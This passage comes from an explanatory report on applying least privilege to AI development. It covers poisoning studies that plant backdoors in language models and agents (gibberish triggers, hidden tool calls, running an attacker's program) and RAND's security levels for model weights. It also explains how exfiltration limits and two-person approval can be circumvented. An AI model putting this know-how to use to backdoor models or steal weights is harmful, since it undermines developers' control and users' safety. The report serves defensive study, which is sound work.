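That is about twice Wikipedia's share. The estimate may be too high, because Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters and posted nothing on real websites, some of which block automated comments. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on a page, but the text of the advertisement never reached the training data.

### How much poison it takes

Whether 0.13% is a lot depends on how much poisoned text it takes to compromise a model. Researchers used to express this amount as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were fairly safe, since even a small percentage of a huge dataset is a lot of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing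 Institute.

Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document was a snippet of normal text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger while writing normally without it, but 100 documents were not enough for any of them.

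Larger models trained on more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each weight. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. For a model with *P* weights, the poisoned share of the data is therefore

(250 × 1,680) / (20 × *P*) = 21,000 / *P*

which halves whenever the model doubles in size. The last column of the table gives the number of documents an attacker would need if success depended on poisoning 0.1% of the data, a rate that earlier researchers had used.

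| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The shrinking share makes spot checks less useful. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the smallest model's dataset has 12 million documents, and someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the 250. For the largest model's 260 million documents, the chance is about 1%.

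The finding has limits. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They got similar results with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and with one that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The researchers did not test models above 13 billion weights, or whether the backdoors would survive the full training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

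In later experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but the number needed varied widely. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a small fine-tuning study, a backdoor took hold with between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, and the trend was similar for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to teach an agent to make hidden tool calls. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Without enough clean data, however, the backdoor was no longer hidden and became easy to catch. Developers therefore can't use 250 as a safety threshold for other behaviours.

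The evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated the language-switching backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion weights by training it to answer German questions in English. But this directly taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a real defender wouldn't know what that behaviour was. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, and found that fine-tuning on clean data weakened it more in larger models. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the preference in a model with 1.3 billion weights fell from 19 percentage points above normal to 2.6.

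Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with size. They poisoned the pretraining data of three models, then trained each one on clean data to operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program chosen by the attacker. When the trigger was one that can occur in ordinary file names, the model with 4 billion weights ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for the model with 600 million weights. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

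Those experiments used much more poison than Souly and colleagues did. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. At 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model's success rate was still above zero. The two 2026 studies' results may differ because clean training data includes many product comparisons but never the secret trigger, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

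### Substitutes for authorising writers

A developer that can't choose who writes its training data can still record where the data came from, check that it hasn't changed, give some sources less influence, or inspect the data that matters most. These measures can all reduce the model's coverage of rare inputs, and handling those inputs is often the purpose of a general model.

**Provenance** is a record of where each document came from, when the developer collected it, and which programs changed it afterwards. If a website later turns out to be hostile, the developer can use the record to find every document from it and every model trained on those documents. Provenance doesn't keep poisoned data out. The record has to be fairly detailed, since a page's address doesn't show who wrote the comments. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the main text, and comparing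 copies of a page over time to spot new comments.

Keeping these records doesn't exclude any documents from the training data, but requiring every document to have a known author and a clear history would exclude old forums and copies of defunct websites. Those may be the only sources that discuss an obscure tax relief or a discontinued machine.

**Content hashes** are fingerprints like those the release approver signs. A dataset's publisher computes one for every image and distributes it with the image's address, and users discard any download that doesn't match. This stops the expired-domain attack completely, and six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted it. A hash shows only that the content hasn't changed, so it doesn't help if the image was already poisoned when the publisher hashed it.

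Requiring an exact hash match can also discard much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images collected in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, including any that a website had only resized or recompressed. Common subjects, such as cats, can survive this loss because thousands of other pictures remain, but a rare subject may disappear. A looser hash that tolerates small edits would keep more images, but attackers can design a poisoned image to match it.

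Hashes don't help with Wikipedia either, because its content is supposed to change. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. Volunteers undo about 50% of the edits they eventually revert within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave a fifth as much of this vandalism in the snapshot as a five-minute delay. The benefit is smaller for rarely read articles and for languages with few moderators. Those languages already face more risk, as 22 of the 35 non-English Wikipedias in the study were easier to poison than the English one.

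**Trust tiers** give less trusted sources less influence without excluding them. A developer might sample freely from published books, less from ordinary websites, and least from pages where anyone can comment without logging in. Graf and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of such pages, though they didn't test it. Strict labels would be useless here because the integrity equivalent of the high-water mark would give a new file the lowest trust level of its sources, so any model trained on the web would end up in the bottom tier.

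If the developer randomly keeps one in ten documents from the bottom tier, about 25 of an attacker's 250 documents get through, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. But if people discuss the obscure tax relief on only 30 forum pages, about 3 of those get through. The attacker can compensate by planting 2,500 documents, while the forum's users won't write ten times as much. Capping the tier's share of the data would do less than sampling to limit poisoned documents, because even a cap of 0.01% of 260 billion tokens would allow 26 million tokens, over 60 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

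Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, derived the same trade-off mathematically for a simplified model. They capped the influence of every example at a level *τ*, whatever its source. A low cap discards information carried by rare, extreme examples, and this error shrinks in proportion to *τ*^(−*β*) as the cap rises. But a higher cap also gives poison more influence, in proportion to *ε* *τ*^*γ*, where *ε* is the poisoned fraction of the data. The constants *β* and *γ* depend on the data and the attack. Balancing the two errors gives

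*τ* = *ε*^(−1/(*β* + *γ*))

and the remaining damage to the model's performance on clean data is proportional to

*ε*^(2*β*/(*β* + *γ*))

If rare examples carry little information, *β* is large and the exponent is close to 2, so cutting the poisoned data to a tenth cuts the damage to about a hundredth. If *β* = *γ* = 1, the exponent is 1, and the same reduction cuts the damage only to a tenth. Limiting poisoned data therefore protects a model less if the model depends on rare examples. The theory covers a general loss of quality but doesn't predict whether a model will learn a backdoor.

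A stricter option, which Carlini and colleagues raise for web data in general, is to trust a claim only when many independent websites repeat it. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also exclude information that appears on only one site. Carlini and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that careless filters tend to erase the experiences of marginalised people.

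**Review of late-stage data** directs human reviewers to the small datasets that developers use after pretraining, where a few examples can have a large effect. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples that taught models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of them (2%) was enough to make the backdoor work on more than 90% of prompts containing the trigger. At one minute per example, one person could read all 4,500 in 75 hours. Reading the 260 million pretraining documents at that pace would take over 2,000 years of full-time work.

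OWASP advises having different people write, review and deploy late-stage training data, and taking the same care with the feedback and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning. Reviewers can still miss a backdoor trigger that looks like ordinary text, and reviewing late-stage data does not remove a backdoor the model learned in pretraining.

This review doesn't narrow the pretraining data, so it reduces coverage less than the other restrictions do. It can still narrow what the model learns to do with that data, because a cautious reviewer will reject examples they can't judge. If nobody at the firm reads Welsh, the reviewer will probably reject the Welsh letters first.

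## Protecting checkpoints, weights and research code

Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who copies that file gets the product of the whole run. Rebuilding the model from scratch would take the data, the training code and a great deal of computing time. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), which the weights may partly reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimate that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

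Weights are useful only while a program is reading them, so a company can't keep them locked away as it can many other valuable files. In the software firm's access matrix, five of the eight subjects can read a complete copy: the researcher, the training job, the evaluation job, the release approver and the serving job. Encryption protects the weights on disk and in transit across a network, but normally not during use, because each job must decrypt them before the processor can do arithmetic with them.

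If the firm's training run lasts two months and saves a checkpoint every day, the firm has about 60 extra files to protect, and the last few may be nearly as good as the released model. After a theft, the firm can withdraw the thief's permissions, but it can't get the copy back.

### RAND's five security levels

Later work on protecting weights uses the security levels that RAND introduced in its 2024 framework. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. These range from cracking passwords to bribing staff and raiding the building. For each group of attackers, RAND described a security level (SL) that should stop them.

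The experts also scored how likely each attack was to succeed against an average technology company. They gave bribery 1 out of 5 for amateurs (a chance of at most 20%) and 4 for the group that includes crime syndicates (60% to 80%). A bribed employee has valid permissions, so a password check won't prevent the theft, but limiting each employee's access reduces how much a bribed employee can steal.

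Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The last column gives only the measures that limit access to the weights; the full lists are much longer.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Limits on access that it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Lowest necessary privilege, based on a few roles; a log of who accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; frequent removal of unneeded permissions |
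| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces in place of direct reading; caps on the number of people; approval by two people |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Output limits built into hardware; encryption in use; a delay before code changes take effect |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network or special hardware; nobody works on the system alone |

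RAND names least privilege at its lowest security level, but asks only for a few predefined roles there, such as engineering or human resources. Roles that broad would give every engineer at the firm the same access. At security level 2 (SL2), the security team keeps track of which people, devices and programs can access what. But the whole development team may still have access to the weights, and RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks at that level.

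RAND intended these lists as a guide for security teams, not as a standard. Its later report, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026), proposes a standardised set of 262 controls adapted from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. An auditor can check a specific control more easily than general advice, but someone at the company still has to decide what access each job needs.

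In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft requirements for data centres at that level.

### Fewer copies and fewer readers

Strongly protecting one copy of the weights does little good if a researcher has left another on an ordinary server. At SL2, RAND accepts that stray copies may exist inside the company's network, but the company must either prevent copies that break its rules or search for them regularly. From SL3 up, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make their own copies. The firm could also delete most of its 60 checkpoints after choosing one to release.

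Backups add still more copies. A separate RAND list of controls for model weights recommends regular backups, and each one needs the same protection as the original.

The company can then reduce the number of people with access. At SL3, RAND allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a system that limits output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. These permissions expire, so anyone who still needs access has to renew it.

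RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

### An interface in place of the file

Better tools can ease this disagreement, because most people who work with a model don't need the file itself. Many need only a fixed service that takes text and returns text. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two more functions. One runs inputs through the model and returns the last layer's outputs. The other takes gradients for those outputs, which show how they should change, and computes the corresponding gradients for the inputs.

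The security team has to examine each function, because even a harmless-looking one can leak the weights. If a function returns a single weight, a script can call it for every weight in turn. If researchers can choose how the system measures the model's error, one of them can define the "error" as the value of a particular weight and read that value from the result.

Some research needs more freedom than a fixed service allows. One option is a secure server where researchers can run any code but can take out only a small amount of data. Another is a computer in a guarded room, with no network connection and no working USB ports. Researchers can do anything with the weights there, but they may not bring in storage devices, so they leave with only what they remember or write down.

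At the firm, the researcher could send invented letters to a fixed service and read the drafts. The evaluation job could do the same with the held-back letters, and a small program could copy the checkpoint the approver signs off. No one would then need to read a checkpoint, but many existing tools would stop working. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour) gives users full access to the weights.

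Anyone who can change the interface's code can remove its limits, so RAND requires at least two people to approve each change. This rule fails if the code system has an override, or if somebody can edit the files directly. An attacker who controls two employees' laptops could also propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. SL4 adds a delay, for example 24 hours, so that other staff have time to notice the change and block it. Making a full copy of the weights, perhaps for a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

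### Limits on outgoing traffic

A payroll spreadsheet fits in one email, but a large model takes time to move. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, and the only connection out of the server carries at most 10 megabits per second. A byte has eight bits, so a thief needs

(8 × 10¹²) / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds

or about 9.3 days, assuming the thief has the whole connection. A security team that reviews traffic every morning would have about nine chances to notice.

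A thief who expects unusual traffic to trigger an alarm can copy the weights more slowly. Copying 1 terabyte takes 93 days at 1 megabit per second, and more than two and a half years at a tenth of that speed. Slow theft is harder to spot on any given day, but a software update or routine check is more likely to interrupt it before it finishes. The model may also be out of date by then.

A thief using ten such connections in parallel needs only 22 hours, so the limit has to apply to the total across all connections.

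The thief may not need the whole file either. RAND advises assuming that a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight, because models still work fairly well after such rounding. Many large models also consist of separate parts, only some of which handle each input, so stealing perhaps a quarter of the weights might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities. For a model that normally uses 16 bits per weight, the times are:

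| What the thief takes | Size | One connection | Ten connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| All the weights, at 4 bits each | 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| A quarter of the weights, at 4 bits each | 62.5 gigabytes | 14 hours | 1.4 hours |

RAND's limits are far lower than 10 megabits per second. At SL4, hardware such as a bandwidth-limited cable keeps total output per year to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights. For one terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second on average. At that rate, the full file would take 20 years to steal, and the smallest version in the table would take 15 months.

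A limit of 13 kilobits per second also restricts legitimate use, since it allows only roughly 400 tokens of English text per second, which a few dozen people reading answers at the same time could use up. A company can run many protected servers, each with its own limit, but a thief who gains access to several of them can take a different part of the file from each. RAND said the right threshold needed more research. Some of its experts thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm normal work.

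For researchers who run their own code, RAND suggests an output quota, such as one gigabyte a month for each of at most 50 accounts. One account holder would need about 21 years to steal the 250-gigabyte version of the weights, but 50 working together could do it in five months. The quota protects well against one dishonest employee, but less well against an attacker who has taken over many accounts.

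The SL5 standard's *Security Architecture* confines weights to enclaves, each in a single building, that run only tested and signed code. Transfers above an enclave's outbound limit must go by encrypted physical media. This requirement is a serious obstacle to training one model across several sites, which normally exchange updates throughout the run.

### Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use

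Anyone who administers a server can normally read its memory, including decrypted weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that other programs and the machine's administrators can't read. According to RAND, to protect weights this area must generate the decryption key itself and never release it. It must also run only code that the company has reviewed and signed in advance, and that code may output only the model's response.

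RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. But in mid-2024, the versions for graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, weren't ready for production and didn't protect against physical attacks. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes confidential computing among its controls for models in operation. The protection depends on the code as well as the chip, because encryption doesn't protect a weight that the approved program can output.

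For SL5, RAND proposed a device that stores the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. It based the idea on how organisations protect extremely sensitive signing keys, and in 2024 it knew of no such device for AI. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for a whole data centre, with strictly separated parts and one-way data links. Even perfect hardware leaves the model's answers readable, so the company still has to decide who may query the model.

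### Model files from outside

The firm's base model came from another company, and opening a model file can be dangerous. Many older model files use Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, and these can include calls to other functions on the machine. An attacker can therefore make a file that runs a hostile program when loaded, with all the permissions of the account that loads it. If the firm's training job loaded such a file, the program could read the clients' letters.

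Safer formats contain only data. A file in Safetensors, a format Hugging Face developed, first lists the shape and position of each block of weights and then stores the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers without running any code from the file. But the loading program could have security flaws, and some models come with Python code that users must run whatever format the weights are in.

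The firm should review that code like any other outside software and open unfamiliar files in an isolated job with no network connection and no access to the letters. LevelBlue's *Why Principle of Least Privilege Matters More Than Ever* similarly advises running downloaded models under the least privileged account that can run them.

A digital signature helps the firm check where a file came from. The developer computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key, and the firm checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one weight since the file was signed, the check fails. RAND recommends hashes, checksums and signatures for detecting such changes.

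A valid signature proves only that somebody with the developer's key signed this exact file. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign a model that contains a backdoor. Ordinary tests may not reveal the backdoor, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on normal tasks.

RAND gives a similar warning about SLSA, a scheme for recording how a supplier built its software. SLSA doesn't rule out malicious code that the supplier included deliberately, and it doesn't cover the software's dependencies. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* notes that most organisations will use other people's models because training one is expensive, and that they have little or no way to determine the risks. The firm should therefore check the signature, but still give the model as few permissions as possible in case it misbehaves.

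### Research code and ideas

A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but the ideas behind them are spread across code, documents, chat channels and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, which they define as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. They list 44 attack vectors and describe five security levels that build on those for weights.

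The training methods in research code can be worth more than any single model, because a thief can use them to improve every model they build afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A thief needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen method, but could also sell it to somebody who has them.

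Valuable ideas can be easy to steal. One of the most important, the attention mechanism used in modern language models, is simple enough to leak in a phone call or a conversation at a party, which no traffic limit would stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their levels on compartmentalisation, which applies least privilege to knowledge by giving each person only the information their work requires.

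The first two levels require little more than normal good practice. The third adds formal classification of data, a programme for detecting insider threats, and separate network segments. The highest two may involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

OpenAI has operated with much less separation than this, according to a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. Most of the company's code was in a shared repository, and much of its research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, where some employees worried that a determined attacker could find crucial information.

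OpenAI replied that it has restricted access to sensitive work, invests heavily in security, and now regularly reviews its internal tools.

Wide internal access makes every employee's account more valuable to an outsider. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI. OpenAI said the intruder had accessed only Slack channels open to the whole company. Any employee's account would therefore have given the same access. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They also gained access to the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

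In October, the security company Cathedral Systems said it had gained access to Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records.

Employees can misuse access without breaking in. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. BakerHostetler's *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026) describes evidence that he moved more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers out of its systems. He uploaded them to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023, using his normal login and approved tools. While still at Google, he secretly joined and later founded technology companies based in China.

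A thousand files in a year is about three a day, so a limit designed to stop the theft of a terabyte of weights would probably not have stopped him. Narrower permissions would have protected any files his job didn't require. For the rest, Google had to notice he was misusing his access. Prosecutors said Google did detect unusual activity and reported him. BakerHostetler recommends regularly checking that each employee's access still fits their role and current projects, and setting up alerts for unusual downloads and uploads to cloud storage.

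### What restrictions cost researchers

Restricting access to code and ideas slows research. Researchers who don't know that a colleague has already tried something may spend weeks repeating it. AI research grew out of universities, where people discussed their work openly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture because it attracts staff and can lead to breakthroughs.

Delays hurt AI companies more when they are competing. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI as a researcher in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In RAND's 2024 interviews, the most controversial measures at the higher security levels were those that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some experts thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If either group is right,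 SL5 would take up a great deal of researchers' time for little benefit.

If a company moves quickly but leaks its methods, its research also benefits its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, made this point in a 2023 internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Some OpenAI employees have become more worried about openness as AI grows more capable. The company has begun to change its approach, and one person told Reuters that in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

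Companies can protect weights more strictly than ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for the fourth level for its weights but only the second for its insights. This division is sensible if the company has good interfaces that let researchers use weights without reading them. Researchers have to know an idea to use it, so restricting ideas hinders their work more. The company could start by restricting the few projects whose loss would do the most harm and leave the rest of its code open to all its engineers, much as OpenAI says it does.

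## Why a model that must handle unseen inputs holds more than its task needs

The software firm can control who reads the letters and who copies the weights, but it has much less control over what the model learns from the letters. Strict least privilege would limit the reply-drafting model to the information it needs to draft replies. However, nobody can list that information in advance, and the features a model learns for one task often reveal other information too.

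### Needs that nobody can list in advance

The accountancy office's backup program has a one-line specification: copy three named folders to a second disk every night. An administrator can tell from that line that the program needs permission only to read those three folders and write to that disk. If it tries to open a fourth folder, something has gone wrong.

The reply-drafting model has to draft a suitable reply to any letter a client might send. Suppose a letter is 1,000 tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The number of possible inputs is

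100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

The largest training set in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments had 260 billion tokens, or 260 million stretches of 1,000 tokens. There are far more possible letters of that length, so almost any new letter will differ from everything in the training data.

Most of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ sequences are nonsense that no client would send, but nobody has a rule that picks out the sensible ones. Papernot makes the same point about images. We can easily define the set of all possible images by the range of values a pixel can take, but no such definition exists for the set of natural images.

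The firm can trim a cloud account's permissions by logging which ones a job uses, but it can't do the same inside a model. Software testers often measure how much of a program they have tested by counting the lines of code that ran, but as Papernot notes, a single query to a neural network runs nearly all of them, because the computation is mostly matrix multiplication. Counting the neurons whose activity passes a threshold, as some researchers have done, is also unreliable, because what a model has learned lies in complicated arrangements of many neurons. A neuron that stays below the threshold for 10,000 test letters may still matter for the next one.

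The firm also can't predict which features a training run will produce. According to *You Are What You Eat* (2025), engineers can aim for a particular error rate but don't know a system's exact properties and capabilities in advance. One reason is that many different sets of weights fit the same training data equally well. Two runs of the drafting model could get the same score on the held-back letters while relying on different features, so a list made for one might be wrong for the other.

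### Data that might turn out to matter

The same problem arises with training data, where it is also a legal one. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of ways to minimise data in machine learning, that this rule is simple to state but hard to apply. For example, it isn't obvious whether another 20,000 letters are necessary if they would make the drafting model half a percentage point more accurate.

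Some methods can find examples that a model can do without, but Staab and colleagues note that current ones require a developer to collect all the examples first. They can help the firm decide which letters to delete, but not which to avoid collecting.

A learning algorithm may also be unable to discard the irrelevant details within a letter. Suppose only one old letter concerns an obscure tax relief, and it mentions the client's trade, town and boat. The algorithm has no similar letters to compare it with, so it can't determine which detail will help it recognise the next such case, and the safest course is to keep them all. With 20 such letters, it could keep the details that recur and ignore the others.

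Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that in some simple prediction problems, any sufficiently accurate algorithm must store nearly all the information in a large subset of its training examples, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. The problems were variants of two common tasks, predicting the next symbol in a sequence and sorting examples into clusters. The proof doesn't depend on the type of model or how it learns. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for data with many yes-or-no features when only a single example is relevant.

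The proofs are about idealised problems, so the firm can't use them to work out how much of its letters the drafting model has to memorise. But they undermine the assumption that a well-made model would keep only the relevant parts.

Much of what a general model contains may never be useful, but nobody can confidently say which parts. This would be easier with a narrower product. If the firm sold a program that only acknowledged letters and gave an expected reply date, it could list that program's needs almost as easily as the backup program's.

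### Features that reveal more than the task

Suppose the firm could somehow list what its task required. It would still have to stop the model from learning anything else.

Song and Shmatikov, two of the researchers who showed how hostile code can hide data in weights, later studied models trained without such code. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019), they split each model into an encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called a representation, and a classifier, which turns the representation into an answer. Some services run the encoder on the user's device for privacy, so the company receives only the representation and not the original photograph or letter.

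The researchers tested what the company could infer from the representation. They gave an attacker half as many labelled examples as the training set contained. The attacker ran these through the encoder and trained a second model to predict a sensitive attribute from the resulting representations. The researchers also tried censoring, which trains the encoder to hide a chosen attribute. In the version shown here, a simulated attacker tries to infer the attribute during training, and the encoder learns to defeat it. All figures are percentages, except in the last column, which gives percentage points.

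| What the model learned to predict | What the attacker inferred | By guessing | From the representation | After censoring | Task accuracy lost to censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's mortality risk | Age band | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 0.2 |
| Gender from a face (second dataset) | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 0.9 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 0.6 |
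| Age of a tweet's author | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 18.3 |
| Score given in a review | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 1.0 |
| Identity from a face | Whether two faces share a photo | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |

Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning. A model trained only to tell men from women could also pick out the right person from 500 about a third of the time. Some pairs in the table are less surprising because the two labels are closely related, as when a scene type such as "kitchen" nearly determines whether the picture is indoors. But gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the face data, at 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

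In the same study, gender classifiers trained on faces of a single race still produced representations that revealed the race of new faces with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost the same as when the training data included every race. Known censoring methods can't prevent this, because they need a list of attributes to hide and training examples that show them. Censoring is the opposite of a fail-safe default, because any attribute missing from the list stays exposed.

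Access to the model itself creates another risk. Song and Shmatikov kept the early layers of a trained model, added a new classifier, and trained the combined model to predict the sensitive attribute, using 2% to 10% as much data as the original model was trained on. For identifying people, this beat training a new model on the same small dataset by 7 to 15 percentage points. For the health records, it made almost no difference. Someone who copies the firm's weights might turn a harmless model into a harmful one this way, even if the firm has deleted the original letters.

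Censoring the early layers made this harder, but at full strength it also cut accuracy on gender by 20 to 45 points, and the 45-point drop left the classifier no better than guessing.

Song and Shmatikov's tentative explanation is that early layers learn similar features whatever the task, and that varied data pushes a model towards more general features. When they trained one gender classifier on pictures of 50 people and another on the same number of pictures of 500 people, the second learned more complex representations. If they are right, the variety that prepares a model for unseen inputs also makes it learn more than its task needs. But they tested this only on small networks. The other experiments covered two censoring methods, and a better one may exist.

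### Least privilege as a limit on inference

Several researchers had proposed "least-privilege learning", in which a representation would contain what the task needs and nothing else, but none had defined it precisely. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, examined whether any method could achieve it. Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017), in *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*, had considered least privilege more relevant to implementing private training methods than to designing them.

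Stadler and colleagues define a privilege as the ability to learn the value of a particular attribute, which can be any fact about the input, such as whether a client owes tax. The company running the service should be able to infer the label, which is the answer the user wants, but no other attribute. Rauba and colleagues instead define a privilege as the internal computation a model can reach.

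That is too strict, because the label reveals other facts. Suppose the service sorts 100 letters into 50 urgent and 50 routine. The clients owe tax in 35 of the urgent letters and 5 of the routine ones. Without the labels, the best guess for every letter is that the client owes nothing, which is right 60 times out of 100. Somebody who knows the labels can guess "owes tax" for urgent letters and "owes nothing" for routine ones, and be right 35 + 45 = 80 times.

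Stadler and colleagues call what the label reveals its fundamental leakage. A user who wants the label can't avoid it, so their definition counts only what the representation adds. Write *X* for the input, *Y* for the label, *Z* for the representation and *S* for an attribute. The representation satisfies least privilege with parameter *γ* if, for every possible attribute *S*,

Pr[best guess of *S* from *Z* and *Y* is right] / Pr[best guess of *S* from *Y* alone is right] ≤ 2^*γ*

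When *γ* = 0, the representation gives an attacker no advantage beyond what the label gives. If the representation in the example raised the attacker's success from 80% to 92%, the ratio would be 1.15, and *γ* would have to be at least log₂(1.15), or about 0.2 bits.

Even perfect least privilege may permit harmful inferences. In the face data that Stadler and colleagues used, the label "attractive" correlated with gender, so a service that returned only that label would also reveal something about gender. Because nobody could list every attribute a label might expose, they suggest that companies test for the most sensitive ones and tell users what the label reveals.

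### Why a useful representation must leak

Stadler and colleagues measure usefulness on the same scale, as the gain over guessing the most common label. For a classifier that is 90% accurate on two equally common labels, this is

log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = log₂(1.8) ≈ 0.85 bits

Their main result, Theorem 2, is that a representation with usefulness greater than *γ* cannot satisfy least privilege with parameter *γ*. Here *γ* must therefore be at least 0.85. For some attribute, an attacker who sees the representation will do at least 1.8 times as well as one who knows only the label.

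The theorem assumes that every label has a non-zero probability for every input. This is plausible when people disagree about labels or make mistakes. For example, a member of staff might mark any letter as routine, however urgent it seems.

The proof has three parts:

- The encoder sees only the input, so the representation can reveal something about the label only by revealing something about the input. Its usefulness therefore can't exceed its total leakage about the input.
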